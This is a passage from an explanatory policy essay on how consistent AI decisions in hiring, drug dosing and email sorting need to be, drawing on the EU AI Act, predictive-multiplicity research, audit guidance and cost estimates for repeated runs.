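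According to Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, the appropriate level of accuracy under the Act depends on a system's intended purpose and the state of the art. That allows stricter requirements where errors do more harm, but the Act gives no figure. Harmonised technical standards are supposed to supply the details, but they were still in preparation when the paper was written.

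Frohnapfel and colleagues also point out that the Act asks makers to document accuracy for "specific persons". They propose training many models of similar accuracy and calculating each individual's conflict ratio, the share of models that disagree with the majority. If 120 of 200 models would pass an applicant and 80 would reject her, her ratio is 0.4, close to the maximum of 0.5, and a person should decide. A few hundred models may be enough. On one set of American criminal-justice data, 500 models gave conflicting predictions for about 48% of people, compared with 52% for a complete set of more than two million. The legal argument is weaker than the method, because the Act's phrase continues "or groups of persons", so a maker could argue that figures for groups are enough. The researchers also acknowledge that their advice to organisations using these systems goes beyond current duties.

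Yorke, whose labelling experiment showed how unstable individual answers can be, also examined 37 British and EU documents on how public bodies should test or account for AI. Yorke found no common statistic or threshold for agreement between repeated runs. Article 9 of the AI Act requires tests to ensure consistent performance but lets the maker choose the measures and thresholds, provided it does so in advance. A guide for public auditors from six national audit bodies, including Britain's National Audit Office, recommends running the same prompt several times.

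The closest thing to a numerical standard is an example in a British testing framework, in which reviewers must judge more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. That might be enough for summaries of public comments, but for the dose adviser it could mean almost 200 unacceptable doses a month. Yorke suggests that variation may be tolerable while officials are exploring a subject but needs closer examination once the results affect services or budgets. This is an argument for scaling consistency to the stakes, though Yorke didn't test it. The analysis covers the standards set out in the documents, not what public bodies do.

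### Who should set the threshold

The screener's vendor knows most about how its system varies, and the employer knows most about the job, but both save money if the threshold is loose. The auditor shouldn't set it either, because she would be judging the employer against her own preferences. For high-stakes uses, a regulator or professional body should choose the measure and a minimum level of consistency, and the employer could promise a higher one. A retailer can reasonably set its own threshold for sorting email if it does so before the test and publishes it.

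A noise audit, which measures how often people disagree when judging the same cases, offers a starting point for setting a consistency standard. If recruiters who judge the same interviews disagree about 15% of them, the employer would find it hard to defend screening software that gives conflicting results for the same interview more often than that. For drug doses, matching human consistency is not enough, since software can apply a guideline more consistently than a tired doctor.

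A standard also has to specify whether its threshold applies overall or to each job. In the pymetrics data, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which is above the usual American warning level of 0.8. But when Bommasani and colleagues looked at jobs individually, they found that 10.6% of the 772 with enough data fell below 0.8 for Black applicants by a statistically significant margin. Averages can hide inconsistency in the same way. A 3% overall disagreement rate could mean 1% for most jobs and 40% for one that attracts 5% of applicants.

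### When past decisions should bind later ones

Courts follow their earlier rulings so that people can rely on the law and similar cases end similarly. An organisation could also treat past AI decisions as precedents, but only those that a person has reviewed and explained, which excludes most of them. Otherwise, if a borderline applicant had a 50% chance of passing and happened to pass, that random result would become a rule. A suitable precedent would be a recruiter's explained ruling that calming a customer whom the applicant had upset counts as "handling complaints".

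Within one vacancy, such a ruling should apply to everyone, including people the screener has already scored. For later vacancies, the employer can change the ruling if it announces the change and records why. A hospital should be much quicker to change its past practice. When a guideline lowers a dose because patients were bleeding, no patient benefits from getting the old dose for consistency.

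A past mistake should never bind later decisions. The employer that had rejected 11 people based on shortened transcripts couldn't justify rejecting a twelfth by pointing to the others. It should correct the fault for new applicants even if it can't reopen every old case, and it should reopen those it can. Stored scores need particular care because they let an old assessment that no one has reviewed bind other employers. An applicant should at least be able to ask for a new assessment.

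### Whether low-stakes decisions deserve the same consistency

Someone could object that the email sorter should be just as consistent as the dose adviser, because running software again costs almost nothing. This is a good argument for random errors. Suppose half of the sorter's 10,000 monthly errors are random, with a 0.5% chance of occurring each time it sorts any email. Taking the majority result of three independent runs would reduce those 5,000 errors to about 75. At €2 an error, the retailer would save about €9,850 a month before paying for two million extra runs, so it would save money overall if each run costs less than about half a cent.

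Repeating each decision takes little computing for the dose adviser too, but most of the effort in meeting a strict standard goes into having people settle the disagreements. If 3% of decisions change on a second run, pharmacists would have to work out 30 doses a month, which takes seven and a half hours at 15 minutes each. The retailer's staff would have to check 30,000 emails, which would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each, mostly to save someone a day's wait. The retailer should use the majority vote without having staff review the disagreements.

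The vote also does not help customers whose emails the sorter misroutes every time, for example because of imperfect English. To help them, the retailer would have to find and fix the cause, and its monthly sample of their emails would be more useful for that than extra runs.
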